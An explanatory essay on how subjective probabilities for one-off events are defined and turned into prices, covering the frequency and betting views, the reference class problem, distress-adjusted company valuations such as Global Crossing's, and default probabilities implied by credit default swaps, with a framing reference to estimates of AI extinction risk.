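# How markets and institutions turn subjective probabilities into prices and decisions

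## Probability for events that happen once

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Investors, lenders, insurers and public agencies routinely use such numbers, often for events that cannot recur under the same conditions, such as the bankruptcy of a particular company next year or the outbreak of a particular war. Nobody can measure how often such an event happens. Although people stake money on the probabilities of these events, philosophers and statisticians have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether those probabilities mean anything.

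Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, discusses how to make uncertainty usable in a post on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet. She writes that most AI researchers put at least a 5% chance on advanced AI causing human extinction or extreme disempowerment, and that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Some people say they are unimpressed because these figures are subjective, with no measured frequency or formal procedure behind them. Grace thinks this is a bad reason, but instead of arguing the point she looks at how investors treat bankruptcy, another one-off event. No company goes bankrupt often enough for anyone to measure its monthly rate of bankruptcy. Investors guess from the firm's situation rather than dismiss the possibility as speculation. Their guesses lower the share price, and the lower price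 changes other people's decisions. She asks how else society turns private judgements into "admissible forms of uncertainty".

Her comparison could fail in two ways, both of which depend on what a probability is. Guesses about bankruptcy may be better founded than she allows, because many other companies have gone bankrupt and left records. Or investors may not be estimating a probability at all when they judge whether a company will go bankrupt.

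### Frequencies and degrees of belief

On the frequency view, a probability is a proportion. The English logician John Venn wrote of male and female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), gives the simplest version: the probability of an attribute in a finite reference class is the share of its members that actually have it. A reference class is the group of past cases that someone has chosen as comparable to the current one. If 30 of 1,000 retailers failed last year, the probability of failure in that class was 0.03, which anyone can check by counting.

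Defining probability as frequency gives implausible results when the class has only one member. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, however fair the coin was. Similarly, the frequency of a company's bankruptcy next year will be 0 or 1 when the year is over, and until then there is no frequency. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and Hájek observes that small classes have milder forms of it. Two tosses can give only a frequency of 0, 1/2 or 1, and any coin tossed an odd number of times is biased by definition.

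Several frequentists moved to infinite classes to escape this. The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises, who went furthest, defined probability as the limit that the relative frequency approaches in an endless series of trials. He also required that no rule for picking out trials in advance change the limit, so that no gambling system could work. He accepted that a probability defined this way describes only the group. An insurance office can know what share of the forty-year-old men on its books die within a year, but von Mises wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one man, "has no meaning at all for us", even if we know his health in detail. His reasoning would also apply to one borrower on a bank's books.

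Hájek points out that the definition rules out more than von Mises intended. No office has insured infinitely many men, so if the definition is taken literally, the phrase has no meaning even for a million men. A frequentist can reasonably reply that a long record is a good enough substitute for an endless one, but someone then has to judge how long is long enough and whether past conditions still hold, and counting cases can't settle either question.

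The rival view takes a probability to be a degree of belief. Augustus De Morgan, a British mathematician, held in 1847 that this is what we really mean by the word, or ought to mean. On this view, two analysts with different information can give 3% and 8% for the same company without either having miscounted, and an event that happens once poses no special difficulty. But the view offers no reason at the outset to prefer one analyst's number to the other's. Venn objected to it on those grounds, writing that the subjective side of probability "affords in itself no safe ground for a science of inference" (reproduced in Hájek 2023, *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*).

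### One case, several classes

Venn also saw a difficulty in his own view, known as the reference class problem. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, he asks the reader to suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith is a consumptive Englishman, so he belongs to both classes. Both rates are correct, but they support opposite answers to whether his doctor should send him there.

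The reference class problem arises even with ordinary statistics. Hájek considers his own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the survival rate presumably differs across most of the classes that can be built from such facts. The University of Kent's *What should be reported in medical diagnosis and prediction?* argues that a patient whose doctor expects her to live two more years can conclude nothing precise from that figure until she knows how the doctor reached it. Grace similarly notes that even when a million people catch a disease every year, the patient is not the average person with the average body, and no formal process will produce her prognosis.

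Companies present the same problem as patients. Suppose an invented furniture retailer is listed on a stock exchange, has heavy debts and has lost money for three straight years. Suppose also that in a typical year 1% of listed companies fail, 3% of retailers, 6% of heavily indebted companies and 12% of companies with three years of losses. All four rates apply to the firm. An analyst could look only at companies that match it on every count, but the record might hold just 25 of those, of which two failed within the year. That gives a rate of 8%, and one more failure would have made it 12%. If she also requires that the companies sell furniture, operate in one region and have a new chief executive, the firm itself may soon be the only one left in the class. A broader class would give her more cases, but it would ignore most of what she knows about the firm.

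The reference class problem remains even if a probability is a degree of belief, as Hájek argued in "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007). An analyst who gives 8% as a personal belief still has to decide which firms to learn from. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this to medicine and concludes that the choice between interpretations of probability is a distraction from the question of which objective considerations ought to constrain a person's belief about the individual. Hájek notes that the answer "all the relevant evidence" leaves it unclear how to tell relevant evidence from irrelevant without already relying on probabilities.

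*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, purely statistical tools can efficiently minimise the reference class problem across the whole set, even though they cannot solve it for any one member. A bank with 50,000 loans is therefore better placed than a supplier with one large customer. The bank can tolerate being wrong about particular borrowers if its rates are accurate overall, but the supplier needs to know about its one customer.

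### Belief as a betting price

A degree of belief has to be measured before it can enter a calculation. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed a way to do this in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti independently arrived at much the same idea. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the fraction *p* at which they would swap a sum *S*, payable only if the event happens, for the certain sum *pS*, and would be equally willing to take either side of the swap. Someone who regards $8 as the fair price of a claim that pays $100 if a company goes bankrupt this year has a probability of 0.08 for the bankruptcy. This definition ties belief to price and doesn't require the event to be repeatable.

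Inconsistent probabilities can lead a person to accept bets that guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example: a person who believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51 will pay $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1. Such mistakes are harder to spot when the bets look less alike. Suppose an analyst puts 5% on a company's first bankruptcy happening between January and June, 5% on it happening between July and December, and 8% on it happening at any point in the year. A trader sells her the two half-year claims for $5 each and buys the full-year claim from her for $8, with each claim paying $100. She loses $2 whatever happens, because if the company fails in either half she collects $100 on one claim and pays out $100 on another, and if it survives, none of the claims pays.

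Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and de Finetti called beliefs that expose a person to one incoherent. Ramsey noted that any beliefs that violate the rules of probability expose a person to a Dutch book. In 1955 John Kemeny proved the converse, that no one can build a Dutch book against a person whose beliefs obey the rules. The rules therefore constrain beliefs about one-off events even when there is no data.

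Coherence is also a weak requirement. The analyst can repair her numbers by raising the full-year figure to 10%, by cutting each half-year figure to 4%, or by putting 45% on each half and 90% on the year. All three repairs are coherent, but the last will lose her a great deal of money if the company is sound. Hájek gives the deliberately absurd example of a person who is all but certain that a particular sentence rules the universe, yet breaks no rule of probability. Coherence constrains degrees of belief roughly as consistency constrains ordinary beliefs, which can be consistent with one another and all be false.

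Bets are also an imperfect measure of belief. People may bet against their real opinion for tactical reasons. A prize can lose its value in the event that pays it out. Hájek mentions a man who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. A dollar also matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the size of the stakes affects the price. De Finetti suggested keeping the prizes small, but Ramsey had already objected that people do not bother about small amounts.

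Ramsey's own solution was to measure prizes by how much the person wants them. If someone is indifferent between a sure outcome *A* and a gamble that gives *B* if *X* happens and *C* if it does not, then

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where *u* stands for how desirable each outcome is to that person. Consider a supplier who is indifferent between $90,000 now and a promise of $100,000 from a customer who will pay nothing if it fails. If each dollar matters equally to him, set the three outcomes at 90, 100 and 0. His probability that the customer survives is then 90/100, which leaves a 10% chance of failure. But perhaps the missing payment would ruin him, and he finds that as bad as a score of −100. The same indifference now gives 190/200, and a 5% chance of failure. An onlooker who sees only the trade cannot tell a supplier who thinks failure likely from one who dreads it. The same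 ambiguity runs through every attempt to read beliefs out of prices.

### Risk, uncertainty and "we simply do not know"

The betting account assumes that a person has a fair price for every event. Frank Knight doubted this. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he separated risk, where people can work out the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. His example of risk was champagne production. Producers don't know which bottles will burst, but a steady proportion do, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost and include it in the price. Founding a business or launching a product involves uncertainty, because each situation is too nearly unique to belong to a useful class of similar cases. Knight thought that profit was the reward for bearing uncertainty, which nobody could insure against.

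In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) argues that for some future events there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". His examples are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in the social system of 1970. He does not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he considers life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather only moderately so. Because people must still act, he says, they behave as if they had a list of prospective gains and losses, each already multiplied by its probability. He accuses the economics of his day of being a "pretty, polite" technique for hiding how little anyone knows about the future.

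This passage is awkward for Grace's comparison. If Keynes is right, the price investors put on the danger of bankruptcy shows only that they had to settle on some price, not that they knew anything worth calling a probability. Several of his examples also bear directly on companies, since a manufacturer's survival over the next twenty years may depend on the interest rate and on whether its main product becomes obsolete.

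Ramsey could answer that every decision is in a sense a bet. A bank that lends to the manufacturer at 7% and would refuse at 5% has acted on some view of the danger, whatever its officers say about the limits of knowledge. Knight partly conceded this, observing that a businessman estimates how things will turn out and probably also estimates the chance that he is right. But neither point establishes that the view amounts to a single number. Someone might pay no more than $2 for the $100 claim on a bankruptcy and refuse to sell it for less than $10. She won't trade between those prices, so no Dutch book can be made against her, and her behaviour fits any probability from 2% to 10%. The betting account leaves this part of Knight's doubt unresolved. Economists now call it ambiguity, which means doubt about what the probability is rather than about the outcome.

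Writers disagree about whether the gap deserves its own category. *Risk and uncertainty*, a forum post that questions the dichotomy, quotes the philosopher Dominic Roser's summary of a view he rejects, that people facing uncertainty do not even have probabilities. Scott Alexander defends single numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He gives 50% for heads on a fair coin, 50% for a coin he suspects of bias in an unknown direction, and 50% for an unidentified process whose results someone has secretly labelled heads and tails. He knows very different amounts about the three, but he thinks the number need not convey this, since anyone curious about the evidence can ask. That seems right about what a probability means, but it is less help to a buyer who has only the number, or only a price, and nobody to ask.

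### Between the coin and extinction

Keynes ranked his examples from roulette through mortality and weather to war. Alexander, who takes the other side of the argument, has a similar order. He says people can hold a probability most firmly for a coin toss, less firmly for tomorrow's rain, less firmly still for a president's impeachment or a landing on Mars, and least firmly for the future of AI. Both treat this as a matter of degree, and bankruptcy falls somewhere in the middle.

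| Event | Comparable past cases | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss of a coin | As many as anyone cares to produce | Whether coin and toss are fair |
| Death of one forty-year-old man within a year | Very many, in many overlapping classes | Which class suits him |
| Rain in one town tomorrow | Thousands of similar days | How far to trust the forecast today |
| Bankruptcy of one company this year | Many failures of other companies | Which companies resemble it, and what its own circumstances add |
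| People landing on Mars before 2050 | Earlier space programmes, loosely similar | Most of the particulars |
| Human extinction from AI this century | None | Nearly everything, including which analogies to use |

For a company, then, an analyst has rates for classes and no rate for this firm this year. She bridges the distance by starting from a class and adjusting for what she learns. Suppose that 3% of retailers fail in a year, and that she hears her retailer has asked its suppliers for more time to pay. Suppose further that 40% of the retailers that fail make such a request beforehand, against 4% of those that survive. The rules of probability then give

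(0.03 × 0.40) / (0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.04) ≈ 0.24.

The 3% comes from a record. The 40% and the 4% might too, if somebody has kept track of such requests, but more often they are her own estimates from experience. The 24% is only as reliable as the three figures it is calculated from. Grace is right that the figure for a particular firm involves guesswork, but she understates how much it can be based on counted cases. For extinction, there is no recorded rate equivalent to the 3%.

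A forecaster can use other companies' failures to check her probabilities as well as to form an initial estimate. She is well calibrated when her probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% probability occur. Calibration describes many forecasts together, so no single outcome can establish or refute it. War came to Europe thirty-one months after Keynes's article appeared, but we cannot tell from that whether 30% or 80% would have been the better estimate in early 1937.

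Ramsey had an early version of this idea. He imagined a person who habitually concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, and asked how confident that person should be. He answered that the best degree of belief will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This brings frequency back, but the class that matters is now the set of occasions on which the forecaster said "10%", and the firms in it need not resemble one another. Calibration has limits as a check even where data are plentiful. If 3% of retailers fail every year, a forecaster who says 3% about each of them is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dying firm from a healthy one.

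A good track record gives subjective probabilities more authority. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, argues that impersonal probabilities that survive thorough testing acquire features of objective ones. He also defends what he calls Jeffreys's law, that two successful forecasters must make forecasts close to each other. Alexander gives the example of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong competitive record. When they put 17% on an impeachment, he says, an oil trader who relies on their number will do better over the long run than one who picks a number at random. He sees no reason not to call such a number a "chance".

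The sharpest reply, from the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, is that skill at forecasting elections does not show that a person's number for an unprecedented event is any good. *Not Even Wrong* accepts that a forecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful, because roughly 17% of the hundreds of other things to which the same forecaster gave 17% happened. But those questions had short horizons and a history of similar events, and extinction has neither. Alexander answers that nobody starts from nothing. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which argues for a low figure, but AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, which argues for a higher one. This is the reference class problem again, with no cases on which to test the choice of class. He adds that a person with no knowledge should say 50%, which is hard to accept, since a list of three possibilities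 (extinction by AI, extinction by something else, survival) would suggest a third just as naturally.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) grants that experts' best guesses may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophe, and adds that analysts can ask experts for things other than probabilities. Forecasts about companies are much easier to check. A credit analyst who estimates 2,000 firms' chances of default within a year can compare them with 2,000 outcomes when the year ends, though even that may be too few to check her lowest probabilities.

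## How a company's valuation includes the chance of failure

An investor who thinks a company might fail still has to decide what its shares are worth. The usual tool is discounted cash flow valuation, in which an analyst forecasts the cash the company will produce for its owners and lenders, then reduces each amount based on how far off and how risky it is.

At a yearly return of 8%, $100 due in one year is worth $92.59 today, because $92.59 invested at 8% grows to $100. By the same reasoning, $100 due in ten years is worth $46.32. The 8% is the discount rate, which is the return that investors could expect elsewhere for a similar risk. If *CF* is the expected cash flow in each year and *r* is the discount rate, then

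value = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Analysts usually forecast cash flow for each of the next five or ten years, then add a terminal value, a single figure for what the company will be worth when the forecast ends. If cash flow grows at a constant rate *g* forever after that, the terminal value is the following year's cash flow divided by *r* − *g*, where *r* is the discount rate. If that cash flow is $10 million, growth is 3% and the discount rate is 8%, the terminal value is $200 million. Aswath Damodaran (2016), a finance professor at New York University, calls the terminal value by far the largest single cash flow in any such valuation and the source of the worst errors.

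In principle, a forecast that runs for ever can still allow for bankruptcy, because an expected cash flow is an average over everything that might happen. If a firm has a 30% chance of not surviving next year, the average should include that 30%. But Damodaran's paper *Dealing with Distress in Valuation* describes a sloppier practice, in which analysts apply a growth rate to current earnings, or sketch an optimistic path to profit for a company that is losing money. They end up with a going-concern value, which is what the company is worth if it survives.

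Analysts defend leaving the chance of failure out of a valuation in several ways. Some say that they value only large listed companies, which rarely fail, but Enron had a market value of more than $70 billion a few months before it collapsed. Others assume that a sound company can always raise money to get through a bad year, which was nearly true in 1999 but false in 2001. A third defence is that a failing company can sell its assets for everything they would have earned, so failure costs the owners nothing. However, companies that have to sell quickly seldom get that price, especially for products they have not yet developed.

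### Weighting the outcomes or raising the rate

Damodaran's preferred method is to value the company as a survivor, estimate what its assets would fetch in a forced sale, and average the two figures using the probability of failure, *p*:

value = survival value × (1 − p) + distress-sale value × p

In *The Disruption Dilemma*, Damodaran applied this to the American department store chain JC Penney in 2016. He valued its operations at $5.94 billion if it survived. He used its bond rating to put the chance of failure at 20%, and expected a sale in that case to bring in half as much. The weighted value was $5.35 billion, only 10% lower, because failure would have destroyed only half of the value.

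The alternative is to leave the cash flows alone and raise the discount rate. The arithmetic is simplest for a company that earns a level income *C* for ever, fails at a constant yearly rate λ, and leaves nothing behind when it does. Its chance of surviving to time *t* is e^(−λt), and a dollar received at time *t* is worth e^(−rt) today. The income expected at that time is therefore worth C × e^(−(r + λ)t) today, and adding this up over all future time gives

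value = C/(r + λ).

With an income of 10 and a discount rate of 8%, the company is worth 125 if it cannot fail. A failure rate of 2% a year lowers the value to 100, and a rate of 3% lowers it to about 91.

In this special case the two methods give the same value, because multiplying each year's income by the chance that the company is still operating has the same effect as adding λ to the discount rate. They give different values if the owners recover something after failure. If the owners of the same company would recover 40, a failure rate of 2% gives a value of (10 + 0.02 × 40)/0.10, or 108. Adding about 1.3 percentage points to the discount rate also gives 108, so an analyst who added the full 2 points would undervalue the company.

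A raised discount rate also doesn't show when a company is most likely to fail. A company with a 20% chance of failing tomorrow and no risk of failure afterwards is worth 125 × 0.8, or 100, the same as the company with a 2% yearly failure rate. Yet the second company has a 63% chance of failing within fifty years.

In *Regime Change and Value*, Damodaran bases his preference on a distinction between two kinds of risk. Going-concern risk is the risk that cash flows in, say, year three will differ from the forecast, and truncation risk is the risk that the company won't survive to year three. He thinks discount rates suit only going-concern risk. Analysts who raise the rate for fear of bankruptcy still assume the cash flows continue forever, which he calls an internal contradiction, and they tend to make up the size of the increase. *Dealing with Distress in Valuation* adds that much of the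 value still comes from the terminal value, so this method only partly counts the largest loss in a bankruptcy, the loss of all later cash flows.

The charge of contradiction goes too far, because adding λ to the discount rate is a legitimate way to reduce the expected cash flows, as the level-income case shows. *Valuation of Cash Flows with Time-Varying Cessation Risk* (Saha and Malkiel, 2012) derives adjusted discount rates for a risk of failure that changes over time and applies them to American start-ups. Damodaran's criticism of how analysts use the method is stronger. An analyst who raises the rate from 8% to 12% because a company looks shaky has, in effect, assumed that it faces a 4% annual failure rate forever and that nothing is recovered if it fails. She may never have asked whether she believes that.

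His own formula also takes a shortcut. It treats a failure at any point in the forecast as if it happened at the start, so it leaves out the income the owners would have collected before the failure. Suppose the level-income company has a 2% chance of failing each year for ten years and no chance after that. Its chance of failing within the ten years is 18%, and the formula values it at 102, when it is worth about 109. An analyst can avoid this error by multiplying each year's cash flow by the chance that the company survives that long. If the chance of failure is 20% in the first year and 10% in the second, she multiplies the second year's cash flow by 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The main argument for the shortcut is that few analysts can give a separate probability for every year.

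### Global Crossing, late 2001

Global Crossing, a Bermuda-based company, built a worldwide fibre-optic network during the telecoms boom. By late 2001 it had annual revenue of $3.8 billion and an operating loss of $1.9 billion. In *Valuing Equity in Firms in Distress*, Damodaran first valued it assuming it would recover. He projected that it would consume cash for four more years and that its profit margins would then rise to those of a healthy telecoms company by year ten. He started with a discount rate of 13.8% and lowered it to 7.36% as the company became safer.

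These assumptions gave a value of $5.53 billion for the operating business. When his forecasts are discounted separately, the first ten years are worth about minus $3.5 billion and everything after them is worth about $9.1 billion, so the value depends on the company surviving those ten years. Adding $2.26 billion of cash, then subtracting debt with a market value of $4.92 billion and a small sum for managers' share options, left $2.85 billion for shareholders, or $3.22 a share.

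He took the chance of failure from the price of one of the company's bonds. The bond promised $120 a year for eight years and $1,000 at the end, and it traded at $653. US government bonds, which investors treat as free of default risk, paid 5%. If π is a constant yearly chance of default, and bondholders get nothing afterwards, then

653 = Σ 120(1 − π)ᵗ/1.05ᵗ + 1000(1 − π)⁸/1.05⁸,

where the sum runs over years one to eight. The only value of π that fits is 13.53%. The chance of lasting ten years at that rate is 0.8647¹⁰, or 23.37%, which leaves a 76.63% chance of failure.

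The price alone does not determine the chance of default. The same $653 would imply a higher chance if bondholders expected to recover part of their money, and a lower one if they also demanded a premium for bearing the risk.

For the failure case, he assumed that a forced sale would raise 15% of the assets' book value, or $2.18 billion. PSINet, another telecoms company in distress, had recently received less than 10%. Even with its cash, Global Crossing would then have had about $4.4 billion to meet debts of $7.6 billion, and shareholders come last. His slides put the sale at 25% of book value, which makes a large difference to lenders and none to shareholders, who get nothing either way. The weighted value of a share was therefore

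$3.22 × 0.2337 + $0 × 0.7663 = $0.75.

The zero in that sum reflects limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but need not cover the company's remaining debts. Suppose a company owes 100 and its assets will turn out to be worth either 160 or 40, with equal probability. Shareholders get 60 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, so the shares are worth 30, even though the assets on average only just cover the debt. That value comes at the expense of the lenders, who get back only 40 in the bad case.

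An analyst must therefore subtract the debts in each outcome before averaging. Averaging Global Crossing's assets first and then subtracting its debts would give only about $0.32 a share, because that calculation in effect makes shareholders pay part of the shortfall. On these figures, limited liability was worth about $0.43 a share to them.

Damodaran could have used bond ratings instead. Rating agencies grade bonds by their risk of default, and decades of records show how often bonds of each grade have defaulted. *Dealing with Distress in Valuation* gives Global Crossing's rating as CCC, a grade with a ten-year default rate of 51.38% between 1971 and 2001. His slides use the slightly better grade of B−, with a rate of 42.12%. The choice greatly changes the value of a share.

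| Basis for the ten-year chance of failure | Chance | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| None (survival assumed) | 0% | $3.22 |
| Record of bonds rated B− | 42.12% | $1.86 |
| Record of bonds rated CCC | 51.38% | $1.57 |
| Price of the company's own bond | 76.63% | $0.75 |

The rating record gives the frequency of default among CCC companies over three decades, but most of those companies were very different from a fibre-optic network in a glut. The bond price was specific to Global Crossing and could change within a day, but it reflected investors' dislike of risk as well as their beliefs about default. Many companies keep operating after a default, so neither figure is simply the chance that the company will close.

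The shares were trading at $1.86, almost exactly the value in the B− row. The match is weak evidence for that row's assumptions, because other assumptions give the same price. For example, an investor who thought a surviving Global Crossing was worth $6 a share would have been accepting a 69% chance of failure at $1.86. Damodaran also notes that shares in a distressed company may trade above their discounted cash flow value because they can behave like an option, with a large possible gain and a small fixed loss.

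Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002. Its shares had closed at 51 cents the Friday before, down from a peak of $61.06, and the proposed restructuring gave existing shareholders no part of the new company (CNN/Money, *Global files for bankruptcy*, 2002). The old shares had fallen to five cents by June 2002 (Global Crossing's overdue annual report, 2003) and to 1.9 cents a year later (the new company's *Form 10-K*, 2004). The business survived, and when the reorganisation took effect in December 2003, the Singaporean company ST Telemedia received 61.5% of the new equity for $250 million and former creditors received the rest (Lightwave, *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11*).

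Damodaran was right that failure would leave shareholders with nothing. One bankruptcy cannot show whether 77% or 51% was the better estimate, but its timing is evidence against a constant yearly failure rate. At 13.53% a year, the chance of failing within three months was under 4%. In his notes on *Declining companies*, Damodaran concedes that a distressed firm's risk of failure is greatest in the early years and declines later.

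### Drugs and takeovers

The same weighting applies to other events that happen once. A new drug must pass three phases of human trials and a regulator's review, and it earns nothing if it fails at any stage. Analysts multiply its future profits by the chance that it passes every remaining stage, and the cost of each trial by the chance that the drug reaches that trial.

Take an invented drug about to enter Phase II. Its profits would be worth $1,200 million today if approval were certain. The Phase II trial costs $20 million and the Phase III trial $100 million, also in today's money. Suppose the chances of success are 30% in Phase II, 60% in Phase III and 90% at review, so that the chance of approval is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 16.2%. The drug is worth

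0.162 × 1,200 − 20 − 0.3 × 100 ≈ $144 million.

If Phase II succeeds, the chance of approval rises to 54% and the value to $548 million. If it fails, the value is zero. The discount rate does not need to be higher to account for the risk of failure, because the success rates already include it.

Drug analysts have far more past cases to count than anyone valuing a single distressed telecoms company. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019) draws on more than 21,000 compounds, but some of its results still differ significantly from widely cited figures. A common estimate is that about 10% of drugs entering Phase I win approval, but the rate depends heavily on the disease, so analysts still face the reference class problem even with better data. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 19.1% for blood disorders and 4.5% for respiratory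 disease. For a drug that would be worth $1 billion once approved, those rates give expected values of $191 million and $45 million before trial costs.

Holding many drugs reduces an investor's exposure to an error in the estimated chance of success of any one drug, but not to an error that affects all of them. *The Health of Nations Fund* simulates a $12.5 billion fund that finances a large portfolio of drugs. Its shareholders earn an average of 12.0% a year with the historical success rates, and 10.3% if every rate is a tenth lower.

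In a takeover, traders often run the calculation backwards, from a price to a probability. Suppose a buyer has offered $50 a share for a company, and analysts think the shares would fall to $35 if the deal collapsed. The shares trade at $47. If that price is the weighted average of the two outcomes, then

p = (47 − 35)/(50 − 35) = 80%.

The offer and the market price are public, but nobody can observe the $35 fallback price unless the deal fails. If the fallback price is $40, the implied chance of completion is 70%, and if it is $30, the chance is 85%. If the $50 will arrive only in six months and interest rates are 4%, it is worth about $49 today, which raises the implied chance from 80% to about 86%.

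### Judgement and error

Analysts can sometimes estimate a company's chance of failure from data on past bankruptcies. Hundreds of firms go bankrupt every year, and statisticians compare them with survivors to see which features, such as heavy debt or little cash, came before failure. Edward Altman's Z-score of 1968, an early version of this method, combines five financial ratios to separate likely failures from likely survivors. It does not give a probability, so analysts who need one use related statistical models. Analysts can also simulate the company's future thousands of times and count how often it runs out of money. The resulting probability depends on their assumptions about how revenue and margins might vary and what level of losses would cause the company to fail.

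Some risks have no past cases from which to estimate a probability, so the valuer has to rely on judgement. Damodaran valued the Saudi state oil company Aramco at about $1.65 trillion, then subtracted roughly 10%, or about $165 billion, for the possibility that a change of regime would cost shareholders part of their claim. He admitted that the adjustment had seemed completely arbitrary. In his follow-up, he put the long-run chance of regime change at "perhaps as high as 20%", without citing any record of comparable cases.

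A common mistake is to count the same risk twice. Damodaran's *Ten Myths About Discounted Cash Flow Valuation* gives the rule that an analyst adjusts either the cash flows or the discount rate for risk, but not both. In the level-income example, an analyst who raises the rate from 8% to 10% to account for possible failure, and also applies a 20% chance of failure, gets a value of 80 instead of 100.

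The Global Crossing valuation is open to the objection that it counts the chance of failure twice. Its early discount rate of 13.8% included a borrowing cost of 12.8%, of which eight percentage points were extra interest that lenders charged because the company was risky. Damodaran then applied the 76.63% chance of failure on top. He argues that a surviving company has to pay the interest it promised, so the promised rate is its true cost of borrowing. That argument is hard to accept, because discounting a bond's promised payments at its promised yield gives the bond's market price, which is already lower because of the risk of default.

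An outcome left out of a valuation is harder to spot. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that also owns the AI developer xAI, planned to sell its shares to the public at $135 each in June 2026. In *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, a report for the research firm Morningstar, Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) valued a share under three scenarios for the company's plan to put data centres in orbit: $41 if the plan failed, $70 if it worked on a modest scale and $154 if it succeeded spectacularly. Weights of 43%, 50% and 7% gave an average of about $63. Even the worst scenario leaves a solvent company with a valuable launch and internet business, so the average gives no weight to the chance that SpaceX itself becomes insolvent.

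Damodaran (2026), in *To a Trillion(s) Dollars and beyond*, valued SpaceX as a whole at $1.22 trillion, using a discount rate of 8%. Cape Fear Advisors, in the newsletter article *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, points out that he left the chance of failure in his spreadsheet at zero, though he had given Airbnb 10% and WeWork 20% before they listed. The spreadsheet assumes that failure would destroy half the value, so each percentage point of failure risk would lower the valuation by about $6.1 billion. A 10% chance of failure would lower it by about 5%, or $61 billion, which is a smaller effect than that of many of his other guesses.

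An analyst can also start from the price and look for probabilities that justify it. Owens and colleagues calculated that the $135 offer price required a 77% chance of the best scenario and a 23% chance of the middle one. They published this to show how demanding the price was, but someone trying to sell the shares could present the same 77% as a forecast. Damodaran expected many analysts already committed to recommending SpaceX to use comparisons with other companies in a similar way, as "an ex-post rationalization".

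Readers can seldom tell from a finished valuation how the analyst arrived at the chance of failure, but her revisions over several years may help. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Damodaran put Tesla's chance of failure at 20% in 2019, when its debts looked dangerous, and at 10% in early 2020. He cut it to zero in 2021, after Tesla had begun to make money and held more cash than debt coming due. Readers could check those reasons in Tesla's accounts without looking at its share price.

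## How default probabilities are read from credit prices

An analyst estimating a company's chance of default can often start from credit prices, because lenders charge riskier borrowers more. Investors can also trade default risk separately from the debt, using a credit default swap. The buyer of the swap pays a yearly fee and receives a payment if a named borrower defaults.

The buyer of a credit default swap pays a fee in quarterly instalments (*Oracle and CoreWeave Credit Default Swap Spreads Widening*, 2025) and, if the borrower defaults, receives the difference between the bonds' face value and their market value. Suppose a pension fund buys five years of protection on $10 million of a retailer's bonds for 2% a year. It pays $200,000 a year as long as the retailer doesn't default. If the retailer defaults in the third year and its bonds then sell for 40 cents on the dollar, the seller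 owes the fund $6 million and the contract ends. The fund doesn't have to own the bonds, so investors can also use swaps to bet on a default or hedge a related loss.

Traders call the fee the spread and quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In July 2026 the five-year spread on the software and cloud company Oracle reached 212 basis points. At that spread, insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds cost about $212,000 a year, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt*.

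### From a fee to a probability

Let *s* be the spread and *R* the recovery rate, which is the share of a debt that creditors get back after default. Let λ be the default intensity, the yearly rate at which a borrower that has survived so far is likely to default. In a short period of length *dt*, the buyer of protection pays s × dt and can expect to receive λ(1 − R) × dt. The contract favours neither side if the two amounts are equal, which gives

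s = λ(1 − R).

The same equation holds over a whole contract of *T* years if λ and *R* stay constant. Weighting each payment by the chance that the borrower survives until then, and discounting it at the interest rate *r*, as for the company with a level income, gives

value of the fees = s × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−(r + λ)t) dt

value of the protection = λ(1 − R) × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−(r + λ)t) dt.

The integrals cancel, so the interest rate and the length of the contract drop out. The chance of default within five years is then

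1 − e^(−5λ).

Traders usually assume that holders of ordinary unsecured bonds will recover 40%. On that assumption, Oracle's spread of 212 basis points implies a default intensity of 0.0212/0.6, or 3.5% a year, and a 16% chance of default within five years.

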